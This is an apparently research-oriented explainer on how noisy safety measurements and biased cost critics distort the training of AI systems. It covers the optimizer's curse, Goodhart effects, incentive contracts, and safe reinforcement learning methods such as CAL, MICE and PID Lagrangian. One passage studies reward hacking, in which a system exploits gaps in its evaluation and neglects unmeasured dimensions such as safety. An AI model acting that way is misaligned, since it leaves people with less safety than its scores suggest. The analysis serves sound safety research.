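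### Scores that look better than they are

The developer will record a larger gain in safety than the real one, because the winner's observed harm is below average partly because it really is less harmful and partly because its measurement error was favorable. In the example, the recorded gain is four times the real one at every weight. With w = 1 and 16 candidates, observed harm falls by 3.2 and true harm by 0.8, while the quality measurement is accurate. With w = 0.25, the recorded gains in quality and safety are both 0.89. A developer who adjusted the weight until the two recorded gains matched would choose this weight and would seem to have balanced quality and safety fairly, although the real gain in safety would be only about 0.22.

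*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option will seem to be worth 0.85 on average. This overestimate shrinks slowly as the true values move apart. It is 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart, according to a correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, which were too small because of a simulation error. At two standard deviations, the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option on average.

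For candidates that differ in true value, Arbuzov gives the expected overestimate as

m_n √(V (1 − ρ))

where V is the variance of the score's error and ρ is the reliability of the whole score. With w = 1 in the running example, V is 3 and ρ is 2/5, so the overestimate is 1.34 m_n. All of it falls on safety, since quality has no error.

AI safety researchers treat the same effect as a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its connection to a goal once people optimize for the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call it *regressional Goodhart*. They model the metric as the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise. They consider the effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since one can "just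 use Bayes". Both views hold in the example. If the developer knows the reliability, Bayes' rule gives the weight of 0.25 and corrects the inflated estimate of safety, but it can't recover the safety that exact measurement would have delivered.

Hu and Tang measured the curse in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. After many rounds, accuracy on that set exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In a separate test of single choices using 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the other candidates was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. Shrinking the measured leads by an estimated reliability brought their average to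 within 0.6 points of the truth, compared with 5 points without shrinking. But over whole runs, a rule that used such estimates to decide which rewrites to accept did no better than accepting any apparent improvement. These experiments measured task accuracy, but a developer who chooses among model versions using a small set of safety tests faces the same statistical problem.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure equal to the goal plus an error and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed. If both the error and the goal follow power laws, and extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the highest-scoring options a higher score goes with a lower true value. A cost model that is usually accurate but occasionally gives a very harmful response an excellent score could produce errors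 of this kind.

Training a policy differs from picking one response out of n, but the example carries over if the error belongs to the response. A cost model that underrates a particular response will underrate it every time. The standard training objective, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, set it out, is the expected score minus a KL penalty. Its solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(score / β), where β is the weight on the penalty. If R, C and ε are normal across the reference policy's responses, this gives

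gain in quality = √(2D) / √(1 + 4w²)

gain in safety = w √(2D) / √(1 + 4w²)

where D is the KL divergence, the distance from the reference policy on which the penalty is based. These are the earlier formulas with √(2D) in place of m_n, so at a given distance the table still holds and the observed gain in safety is still four times the real one.

If the error is instead drawn afresh each time someone scores a response, it averages to zero and drops out of the objective, so the optimal policy at a given weight doesn't change. The average score of new samples is then an unbiased estimate.

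### Paying for effort on two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a similar imbalance in the design of pay, where a worker divides effort among several tasks that an employer can measure with different precision. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

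In their model, the worker chooses an effort t_i for each task, and the employer sees t_i plus a normal error with variance σ_i². The wage is a fixed sum plus α_i for each unit of measured performance. The worker dislikes risk, to a degree γ, and a wage that depends on a noisy measure is risky. To keep the worker, the employer has to pay extra for that risk. When the errors are independent and effort on one task doesn't make another harder, the best incentive is

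α_i = b_i / (1 + γ k_i σ_i²)

where b_i is the value of a little more effort on task i and k_i is how quickly further effort becomes burdensome. A noisier measure should carry a weaker incentive because each unit of incentive exposes the worker to more risk.

When tasks compete for effort, the incentive on the cleanly measured task should fall too. Take two tasks worth 1 per unit of effort, with an exact measure for one and an error variance of σ² for the other. Let the burden of effort be ½t₁² + ½t₂² + s t₁t₂, where a positive s means that work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula then gives

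α₂ = 1 / (1 + γσ²) for the noisy task

α₁ = 1 − s γσ² α₂ for the clean task

The table shows three contracts for s = 0.5 and γσ² = 1. Net value is output minus the burden of effort and the cost of risk.

| Contract | Incentives (clean, noisy) | Effort (clean, noisy) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| full incentive on both | 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.17 |
| weaker on the noisy task only | 1, 0.5 | 1.00, 0 | 0.38 |
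| weaker on both, by the formula | 0.75, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.17 | 0.42 |

Under the first contract, the worker divides effort equally despite the noise. The employer creates the imbalance by cutting the noisy incentive, as the developer did by reducing w. If the employer leaves the clean incentive at 1, the worker puts no effort into the noisy task. Lowering the clean incentive to 0.75 leads the worker to put some effort into it.

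When an essential part of a job can't be measured, the best contract can be one with no incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that care, and the contractor will do a certain amount of work willingly, a fixed wage is best, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's attention to it. They also discuss two remedies that don't change the incentives: restricting activities that compete for the worker's time, and assigning easily measured tasks to one worker and poorly measured ones to another.

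### From employees to trained policies

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this model to AI. A designer who asks a robot to fetch coffee has set two tasks, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, but the reward may cover only one. For a self-driving car, speed is easy to reward but cooperation with other drivers is not. They suggest that the designer may have to weaken the reward for speed so that the less reliable reward for cooperation can have its full effect, and may sometimes have to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. They argue by analogy and report no experiments.

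The analogy fails for pure noise. In the economic formula, σ² appears only multiplied by γ, the worker's dislike of risk. If γ is zero, both incentives in the two-task example return to 1 however noisy the measure. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) reaches a similar result for a worker who cares only about average pay, with unbiased measures of every task. If the burden of effort grows as the kth power of its scale, the best incentive for each task is its value divided by k, regardless of the amount of noise. The division by k reflects the employer's wish to save on wages, which doesn't apply in training because the reward is only a number.

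A policy trained in the standard way resembles Zuo's worker. Its objective includes the average score but no penalty for variation, so it needs no compensation for an unpredictable reward. Researchers who want a risk-averse policy have to add that aversion. *RiskPO* (2025) proposes an alternative to "mean-based objectives", and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a policy on the average of its worst outcomes, with an adjustable definition of "worst". Training that way on a noisy cost would discourage responses with erratic readings, even if their average harm was low. Without such an objective, the economic case for weakening a noisy incentive doesn't apply.

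Limits on samples and policy movement give a different reason for a lower weight, and this one does apply. A developer has a limited number of samples and can move the policy only so far from its reference, and a heavily weighted noisy signal can use up many of those samples or much of that movement. The weight of 0.25 in the selection example comes from limits of this kind and does not assume a risk-averse agent.

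Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that other parts of the economic theory don't depend on risk aversion. The homeowner's fixed wage is still best for a contractor who is indifferent to risk, because one aspect of the work isn't measured at all. They also note that the best incentives can be exactly the same if measurement error is replaced by manipulation, where the worker can waste effort on inflating the measure. The lesson about competing tasks therefore transfers to harms that the cost leaves out and to systematic errors that a policy can learn to produce, but not to random error.

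In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) define reward hacking as scoring well by exploiting gaps in the evaluation, and argue that it is a stable outcome of training rather than a bug to patch. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. The system's behavior reflects a mixture of the evaluation and the designer's true goals. Dimensions outside the evaluation get weight only from the true goals, so the system never gives them more effort than the designer would want and generally gives them less.

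For example, suppose two dimensions matter equally, the evaluation covers only one, at its true value, and behavior depends half on the evaluation and half on the true goals. The covered dimension then has an effective weight of 1 and the other has 0.5. If quality grows as the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension, although an even split would be best. Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight a *distortion index* and propose computing it before deployment to predict which dimensions a system will neglect.

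Wang and Huang's model contains no noise, so a safety dimension with an unbiased but noisy measure counts as fully covered. The system neglects that dimension only if the designer responds to the noise by lowering the dimension's weight. For example, if the evaluation covers both dimensions but gives safety a quarter of its true weight, the effective weights are 1 and 0.625, and safety gets 28% of the effort instead of half. Wang and Huang predict neglect whenever the evaluation gives a dimension less than its true weight. This prediction is too broad because only relative weights matter when the budget is fixed, so an underweighted dimension can still get too much effort if the others are underweighted more.

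In the example where the evaluation covers one dimension, removing the evaluation would leave weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and restore the ideal split, just as a fixed wage did for the contractor. This works only because the model makes the strong assumption that the system already pursues the designer's true goals to some degree and spends its whole budget with or without an evaluation. A pretrained language model may behave well in some respects without any reward, but nothing guarantees that its existing tendencies match what the designer values.

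Measuring harm more accurately avoids the choice between a weight that lets in too much noise and one that is too small. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, let an employer decide how much to spend on assessing each task and found that spending should rise with the worker's tendency to neglect it. Their worker is averse to risk, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but the selection example also favors better measurement. Averaging 12 independent readings of harm cuts the error variance from 3 to 0.25. The best weight for R − C then rises from 0.25 to 0.8, and the gain in safety rises from 0.22 to 0.60, while quality falls from 0.89 to 0.75. The improvement depends on the readings being independent. By Arbuzov's formula, 12 readings whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones, and would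 raise the gain in safety only to 0.24.

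## Why cost estimates come out too low in simulated control tasks

A safety signal can distort training even when every recorded cost is correct. In most simulated control tasks, the simulator records exactly when a robot touches an obstacle or exceeds a speed limit. But the policy has to act before the costs arrive, so it uses a cost critic to predict them. The critic learns from a limited number of examples, so its predictions contain errors. Even if these errors average zero over all actions, the critic tends to underestimate the costs of the actions the policy chooses.

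### How balanced errors produce low estimates

Suppose a robot can take one of two actions. Action A leads to 8 units of future cost and action B to 12. The critic's estimate for each action is off by 3, upward or downward with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. A policy that picks the action with the lower estimate faces four equally likely cases:

| Error on A | Error on B | Estimates (A, B) | Choice | Estimated cost | True cost |
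|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | 5, 9 | A | 5 | 8 |
| −3 | +3 | 5, 15 | A | 5 | 8 |
| +3 | −3 | 11, 9 | B | 9 | 12 |
| +3 | +3 | 11, 15 | A | 11 | 8 |

On average, the chosen action has an estimated cost of 7.5 and a true cost of 9. If the limit were 8.5, the policy would appear to meet it but would actually exceed it. In one case out of four, estimation error makes the worse action look better. Even when the policy picks the better action, A, the estimate averages only 7, because A is less likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high.

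The same thing happens with any number of actions. Let Q be the true future cost of an action and ε the critic's error, which averages zero. The lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for the action that is truly cheapest, and that estimate is right on average. Therefore

E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traces this result to a 1993 paper by Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz. It is the optimizer's curse, except that the optimizer picks the lowest estimate instead of the highest.

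The error then spreads because critics learn by *bootstrapping*. The critic's target for the current step is the observed cost plus γ times its own estimate for the next step, where γ is the discount factor. If the estimate for the next step is too low, the target is too low, and so the estimate for the current step becomes too low as well. In the example, the lowest estimate is on average 0.5 below the lowest true cost. If every step added the same shortfall and γ were 0.99, the estimate ten steps earlier would be 4.7 too low. Over a very long episode, the total shortfall would approach 49.5. Real critics don't make new, independent errors at every step, so their bias may grow much less.

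Many control policies choose from a continuous range of motor commands, shifting gradually toward those with lower estimated cost rather than comparing a list of actions. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that the same bias appears in these policies. They adapt an argument from TD3, an algorithm for ordinary rewards. The argument requires small policy steps and a critic that doesn't already overestimate the cost. It also applies only while training is pushing the cost down. When the multiplier λ is zero, the cost critic doesn't affect the policy, so the policy has no tendency to pick actions whose cost is underestimated. Raising λ gives the cost estimates more influence and strengthens this tendency.

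### Why a wrong level matters more for cost than for reward

Reward critics have the opposite bias. Their estimates tend to be too high because the policy favors the actions with the highest estimated reward. This often does little harm, because only errors that change the ranking of actions affect the policy's choice. If two actions are worth 5 and 3 and the critic estimates them at 9 and 7, the policy still picks the better one.

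The cost also has to be compared with a fixed limit, so its absolute level matters. Suppose the limit d is 10, the true cost is 12 and the critic's estimate is 9. The correct update would raise λ by 2η, where η is the step size, but an update based on the estimate lowers it by η. The penalty for harm therefore shrinks while the policy is over the limit. If the critic keeps underestimating by 3, λ stops falling only when the estimate reaches 10 and the true cost is 13. Wu and colleagues point out that even a slight error can reverse the update when the true cost is close to the limit.

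How often this reversal occurs depends on how the method obtains the cost it uses to update the multiplier. An *on-policy* method collects fresh episodes with the current policy for each update, so it can average their exact costs and compare the average with the limit. An *off-policy* method also learns from stored episodes. It needs far fewer new samples, but the stored costs come from earlier versions of the policy, so the method of Wu and colleagues compares the critic's estimate with the limit instead.

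On-policy methods that measure the average cost directly are still vulnerable to critic errors, because they use the critic to work out which actions led to the cost. A uniform error mostly cancels in that calculation, but an underestimate concentrated in dangerous states remains and makes those states look safer than they are.

### Checking critics against simulated episodes

In a simulator, researchers can check a critic's cost estimates by running the current policy many times and averaging the discounted costs. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy algorithm with an adaptive multiplier, using 100 episodes per check. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy did poorly at staying within the cost limit.

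Gao and colleagues tested two on-policy algorithms, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian, averaging 1,000 episodes per check. CPO restricts how far each update can move the policy. PID Lagrangian sets λ from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and how fast the cost is rising. The critics in both algorithms consistently underestimated the cost across several tasks, so the bias also occurs when algorithms learn from fresh data.

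Wu and colleagues raised the cost estimates in SAC-Lagrangian, left the rest of the algorithm unchanged, and found that the policy complied with the limit better. This is more direct evidence that low estimates cause violations than the fact that the two coincide.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, reached a similar conclusion, that underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. They trained simulated robots on five navigation tasks with sparse costs, running each method ten times. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost, and the policies exceeded the limit both during data collection and in separate tests. On the navigation tasks where they compared exploration rules, the choice of rule made little difference. By the end of training, the bias of their own method, COX-Q, had fallen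 to about zero, while the rival methods were either too cautious or unstable. Several of those rivals included corrections for underestimation.

### Adding a margin where critics disagree

The method that Wu and colleagues propose, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), replaces the critic's estimate with an upper confidence bound. CAL trains an ensemble of four or six cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights, and computes

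upper bound = mean estimate + k × standard deviation of the estimates

where k sets the degree of caution. Suppose four critics put the future cost of an action at 7, 9, 10 and 10. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation 1.22. With k = 0.5, which Wu and colleagues used for nearly all their tasks, the bound is 9.6. With k = 2 it is 11.4. If the limit is 10, the larger k would turn apparent compliance into an apparent violation.

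The bound makes some safe policies look unsafe, and the policy may lose reward by avoiding them. CAL's second component is meant to win some of that reward back. In the policy update, it replaces λ with

max(0, λ + c (upper bound − d))

where c is a positive constant. With λ = 2 and c = 10, a bound that is 0.1 over the limit raises the effective penalty to 3 at once, and a bound that is 0.1 under lowers it to 1. An ordinary multiplier would take many updates to move that far. The faster reaction keeps the policy from swinging widely around the limit, so it collects more data on similar behavior. The critics then agree more closely and the margin shrinks. In tests on two tasks, the ensemble's standard deviation fell toward zero during training and the upper bound approached the true cost.

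Wu and colleagues varied both k and c. With k = 0, violations were much more common, and on two of the three tasks the policy never settled within the limit. A larger k generally lowered the cost, but too large a value also lowered the reward. With c = 0, the policy oscillated badly, which hurt both reward and safety, while a very large c slowed the growth of reward. Extra critics tended to reduce the cost a little but required more computation.

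Driving tests by Li and colleagues give the tradeoff in numbers. They trained each method once in each of three simulated traffic scenarios and tested every resulting policy on 2,000 episodes. An unsafe outcome was a collision, driving off the road or a severe traffic violation. A timeout meant that the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds. The totals over the three scenarios were:

| Method | Unsafe outcomes | Timeouts |
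|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 330 | 2 |
| CAL | 253 | 19 |
| ORAC | 152 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 138 | 5 |

CAL had about a quarter fewer unsafe outcomes than SAC-Lagrangian and slightly more timeouts. ORAC halved the unsafe outcomes, but its cars often failed to arrive. Cautious cost estimates probably didn't cause this, since ORAC used the same kind of critics as COX-Q in this test and differed in how it explored. Those critics predict a range of possible future costs, pool their predictions, and can discard the lowest ones before averaging. COX-Q did better than CAL on both safety and finishing the task, so improving one doesn't always worsen the other. With only one training run per scenario, small differences may be due to chance. Li and colleagues also ran CAL with one critic update per sample, where Wu and colleagues had usually used 20, because they expected the original setting to be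 too cautious when costs were sparse.

CAL has also run outside a simulator, on an advertising platform where a policy placed bids for 47,244 advertisers and had to meet each one's target return on investment. In the fourth and final week, it brought in more than twice the payments of the best rival algorithm and missed the target 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the rival. Wu and colleagues attribute results like these to approaching the limit from the safe side. A 17% violation rate would still be far too high for most limits meant to prevent physical harm.

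### Why the margin can vanish when harm is rare

Wu and colleagues report in a footnote that the upper bound did not always overestimate the cost as intended. It overestimated from the start on a running task, but not early in training on PointButton2, a task in which a robot must press the right button and avoid obstacles. They attribute this to the sparse costs, which made future cost harder to learn.

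When violations are rare, the set of episodes used to train all the critics may contain none. Every cost in the data is then zero, so all the critics learn estimates close to zero. The standard deviation of these estimates is also close to zero, so multiplying it by a larger k barely changes the bound.

The low estimates early in training probably have a different cause from the selection of actions whose costs happen to be underestimated. Gao and colleagues note that a critic's randomly initialized estimate is likely to be too low in regions where the true cost is high. Training on enough observed costs will correct the estimate, but when harms are rare, there are few costs to train on. An ensemble of critics is therefore least reliable before the first few violations, when a safety margin would be most useful. Li and colleagues suggest replaying costly episodes more often, which is one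 of several remedies for sparse costs.

### Remembering where costs occurred

Gao and colleagues raise the estimates only near known danger. Their method, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), stores the states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar states in memory and computes an extra, *intrinsic* cost:

intrinsic cost = √(sum of ξ / (l² + ξ) over the ten states)

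where l is the distance to a stored state and ξ is 0.001. If all ten stored states are identical to the new one, the intrinsic cost is 3.16 before normalization. At a distance of 0.1 from all ten it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. The critic's target becomes the observed cost plus β times the intrinsic cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

MICE adjusts the weight β during training by comparing the critic's estimates with the costs of sampled episodes, raising β if the estimates are too low and lowering it if they are too high. The formula also multiplies β by γⁿ at the nth update, and with γ = 0.99 this factor is below 0.01 after 500 updates. The extra cost therefore eventually disappears, as the proof of convergence requires, even if the critic still underestimates the cost.

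Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, using six training runs of 10 million steps each. MICE broke the limits less than the algorithms they compared it with, and earned similar or higher reward. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. On the tasks where PID Lagrangian or CPO earned more reward than MICE, they exceeded the limit, and part of their extra reward came from doing so. MICE takes more computation because it searches its memory for every training sample.

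Two comparisons suggest that it matters which states receive the extra cost. In the first, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The reward fell, and the policy broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the estimate equally in every state, so it doesn't distinguish dangerous states from safe ones. In the second, they trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate, the counterpart of TD3's method for rewards. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, which they attribute to correlated errors in the two networks.

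MICE stores only violations that have already occurred. Its memory is empty before the first one, so it doesn't solve the early problem that Wu and colleagues found on PointButton2.

### Raising estimates for unfamiliar actions

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. They add a second term to the usual prediction error in the training objective. This term raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. The two adjustments cancel if the policy behaves as it did when it collected the data. If the policy starts to favor new actions, the critic gives those actions higher failure estimates until there is evidence about them.

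The critic also screens actions before the robot takes them. The policy proposes up to 100 actions, and the robot takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none falls below the safety threshold. Choosing the lowest estimate can again favor actions whose risk the critic underestimates. If 100 actions were equally dangerous and the critic's errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate would be about 2.5 standard deviations too low. The deliberate overestimate has to be large enough to offset this error.

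Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate after an update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where χ is the permitted failure rate, ζ is sampling error, Δ is the average overestimate, δ limits the size of the policy update, and ε_C is the largest expected change in cost in any state. Overestimating risk tightens the guarantee. But with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400 times ε_C, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful unless ε_C is tiny or Δ is large.

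In simulated navigation, object-pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced failure rates by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. Another method, which used an ensemble of critics, also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues lowered the permitted failure rate, the reward grew more slowly. Even with a permitted rate of zero, quite a few failures occurred early on, when the critic was still inaccurate. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. Some failures are unavoidable with this approach, because the critic learns to recognize failure only from examples.

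### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the policy trains only on recorded data, so new experience can't correct an estimate that is too low. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses an upper bound like CAL's, with four critics and k = 2. The method raises the reward when the bound is well below the limit, reduces the cost when the bound is well above it, and balances the two in between. It also keeps the policy close to the behavior in the dataset.

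The table compares this method with two others on four simulated robots that must obey a speed limit. Rewards run from 0 for the worst episode in the dataset to 1 for the best, and a cost of up to 1 is within the limit. CPQ deliberately assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions, while BCQ-Lagrangian uses a multiplier.

| Robot | Guo and colleagues: reward (cost) | CPQ: reward (cost) | BCQ-Lagrangian: reward (cost) |
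|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 (0.89) | −1.01 (0.00) | 0.99 (8.40) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 (0.00) | 0.71 (14.7) | 1.06 (63.94) |
| Hopper | 0.68 (0.79) | 0.57 (0.00) | 0.81 (14.92) |
| Walker2D | 0.74 (0.30) | 0.08 (0.96) | 0.80 (0.07) |

On Ant, CPQ incurred no cost but earned less than the worst recorded episode. On HalfCheetah, its cost was nearly fifteen times the limit, so pessimistic training didn't guarantee safety. The method with the upper bound stayed within every limit, though on Walker2D it earned 0.06 less reward than BCQ-Lagrangian, which was also safe there. These results don't isolate the bound's contribution, because the methods differ in several other ways.

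Other recent methods apply pessimism more directly. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains an offline critic to keep its average cost estimate for unsafe and unfamiliar actions above a chosen minimum. After training, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) screens actions using the highest estimate from four critics. If the critics' errors are independent and normal, this adds about one standard deviation to the mean estimate. The screened policy was more cautious on the task with the largest prediction errors, so poor predictions there may have reduced its reward.

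### What changes when the labels are wrong

Gao and colleagues state that their simulated costs had no noise, and warn that real costs may be noisy. Exact costs let researchers isolate the critic's errors, but they also make some remedies look more reliable than they would be with a faulty detector.

Suppose a detector randomly misses 30% of harms and raises no false alarms. If the true future cost is 10, the estimates of critics trained on its labels will tend toward 7. With more data, the estimates cluster more tightly around 7, so their upper bound also approaches 7, and the policy would pass a limit of 8. If the same detector supplied the episode costs, averaging 1,000 episodes wouldn't reveal the error, and MICE's correction of β wouldn't detect it either.

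False alarms cause a different problem. In the running example, most of the chatbot detector's flags are wrong, so a memory built from them would consist mostly of safe responses, and the intrinsic cost would steer the policy away from those responses. Gao and colleagues suggest storing a state only if its expected cumulative cost is high. This would reduce the influence of isolated errors, but it wouldn't remove an error that the detector makes whenever a response has a particular harmless feature.

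False alarms raise cost estimates, which counteracts the downward bias from selecting for underestimates. If a detector falsely flags 5% of safe steps and γ is 0.99, a policy that never causes harm has a predicted future cost of about 5. Simulators with exact costs show only the downward bias, so results from them can't be used to predict whether a critic trained on such a detector's labels will underestimate or overestimate the cost of harm.

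## Sparse costs and high variance in simulated control tasks

In many simulated control tasks, the cost stays at zero until a violation. A robot that steers toward a pillar for 50 steps and then hits it has a cost of 1 on the last step and 0 on all the others. A single episode doesn't show which of the earlier actions led to the collision, so the policy gradient makes all of them less likely, including harmless ones. These errors average out only over many collisions, which are rare once the robot is fairly safe. Sparse costs also make it hard to set the multiplier λ, because each update is based on an estimate, from a few violations, of whether the policy is over its limit.

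### One cycle of an oscillating multiplier

The multiplier λ can swing even if every measurement is exact. Suppose a robot should commit at most 25 violations per 1,000 episodes, and reward and safety balance at λ = 1. Each round of training reduces violations by 10 × (λ − 1). The update then adds 0.1 to λ for each violation over the limit, or subtracts 0.1 for each one under it.

| Round | Violations | λ after the round | Violations with a proportional term |
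|---|---|---|---|
| start | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| 1 | 35 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 26.6 |
| 6 | 35 | 1 | 26.1 |

By round 3, violations are well below the limit, so λ falls. Once λ reaches zero, it no longer constrains the policy, which then optimizes only for reward, and violations rise. They return to the limit in round 5, but λ starts to rise only in round 6, when violations have reached 35, and the cycle begins again. Violations average exactly 25 over a cycle, so the policy seems to comply on average even though it exceeds the limit in two of every six rounds.

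Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the delay with control theory. The usual multiplier update is an *integral* controller. Its λ depends on the sum of past errors, so λ peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. How fast the swings die out depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. The example has no curvature, so its swings never shrink. In most tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, Stooke and colleagues saw costs oscillate or overshoot the limit and settle slowly.

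Their remedy is *PID control*, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I × (sum of past Δ) + K_D × (latest rise in cost))

where Δ is the measured cost minus the limit, and the three constants set the strength of each term. The proportional term responds to the current excess at once. The last column of the table adds such a term, with K_P = 0.05, to the same example, and violations stay within 4 of the limit from round 2 on. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even if it's still below the limit, and ignores falls.

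In the experiments, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping reward high over a wide range of settings. The derivative term prevented overshoot. Raising K_I to update λ faster also removed the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and the policy earned less reward.

These tests used limits of 25 to 200 units of cost per 1,000-step episode, so violations were common. If violations were rare, measurement noise would add to the effect of the delay. If the robot in the example runs only 100 episodes per round, the standard error at the limit is about 16 violations per 1,000, which is larger than the swing. A policy with a true rate of 35 per 1,000 would have two or fewer violations in 32% of such batches, and the update would then lower λ when it should raise it.

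PID control doesn't remove this noise. The proportional term passes it directly to λ. The derivative term compares two noisy measurements and ignores decreases, so noise alone pushes λ up on average, even when the true violation rate is constant. The integral term can offset this bias toward caution over time, unless that term is already at zero. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms to cope with noisy estimates, but smoothing brings back some of the delay that PID control is meant to remove.

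They also divided the whole objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ can make policy updates so big that learning becomes unstable. In separate tests, they rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Multiplying all rewards by 10 or by 0.1 then barely affected training, although it had a large effect without the rescaling. This rescaling could backfire when costs are sparse, because a batch with almost no violations gives a small cost gradient that is mostly noise, and rescaling would enlarge that noise to the size of the reward gradient.

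### Limiting the chance of ever leaving a safe set

With a limit on average cost, an episode with 100 unsafe steps counts 100 times as much as an episode with one. For some applications, one unsafe step is already a failure. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the probability that an episode ever leaves a set of safe states. The gradient of the probability of staying safe is the average over episodes of

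G × Σ ∇θ log π(a_t | s_t)

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode, and G is 1 if every state was safe and 0 otherwise. An episode with even one unsafe state contributes nothing. If each of 200 steps is safe with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, only 13% of episodes are safe throughout, and the other 87% have no effect on the safety update.

The difficulty changes as the policy improves. Once nearly every episode is safe, nearly every G is 1. The sums average zero when all episodes have equal weight, so they mostly cancel, and the remainder comes from the few unsafe episodes. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from G gives weight only to those episodes. At a violation rate of 1%, this would reduce the mean square of the estimate by a factor of 99, provided the sums are about as large in unsafe episodes as in safe ones, but the estimate would still depend on one episode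 in a hundred.

Variance also arises because G covers the whole episode. An ordinary policy gradient weights each action using only the rewards that follow it. Here, the weight also depends on what happened before the action, which the action could not have influenced.

Chen and colleagues reduce the variance with an *actor-critic* form. At each step, it replaces G with the probability of staying safe from then on, multiplied by 1 if the episode has been safe so far and 0 otherwise. If a robot crashes at step 150, the first 149 steps still contribute to the update. They prove that the sum of the new weights varies less than the sum of the old ones, but note that the proof omits the ∇ log π terms, so lower variance in the full gradient remains an intuition. The proof also uses the true probability of staying safe, which a critic has to estimate in practice. If the critic underestimates danger,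 as cost critics tend to, the gradient will be biased.

Another option is to count unsafe steps again and set the limit low enough to guarantee the required share of safe episodes. If episodes average at most 0.05 unsafe steps, at least 95% of them must be safe throughout. Step counts give a less noisy gradient, but the limit can be far too strict. If an unsafe episode typically contains ten unsafe steps, the limit allows only 0.5% of episodes to be unsafe, a tenth of the 5% the designer would accept.

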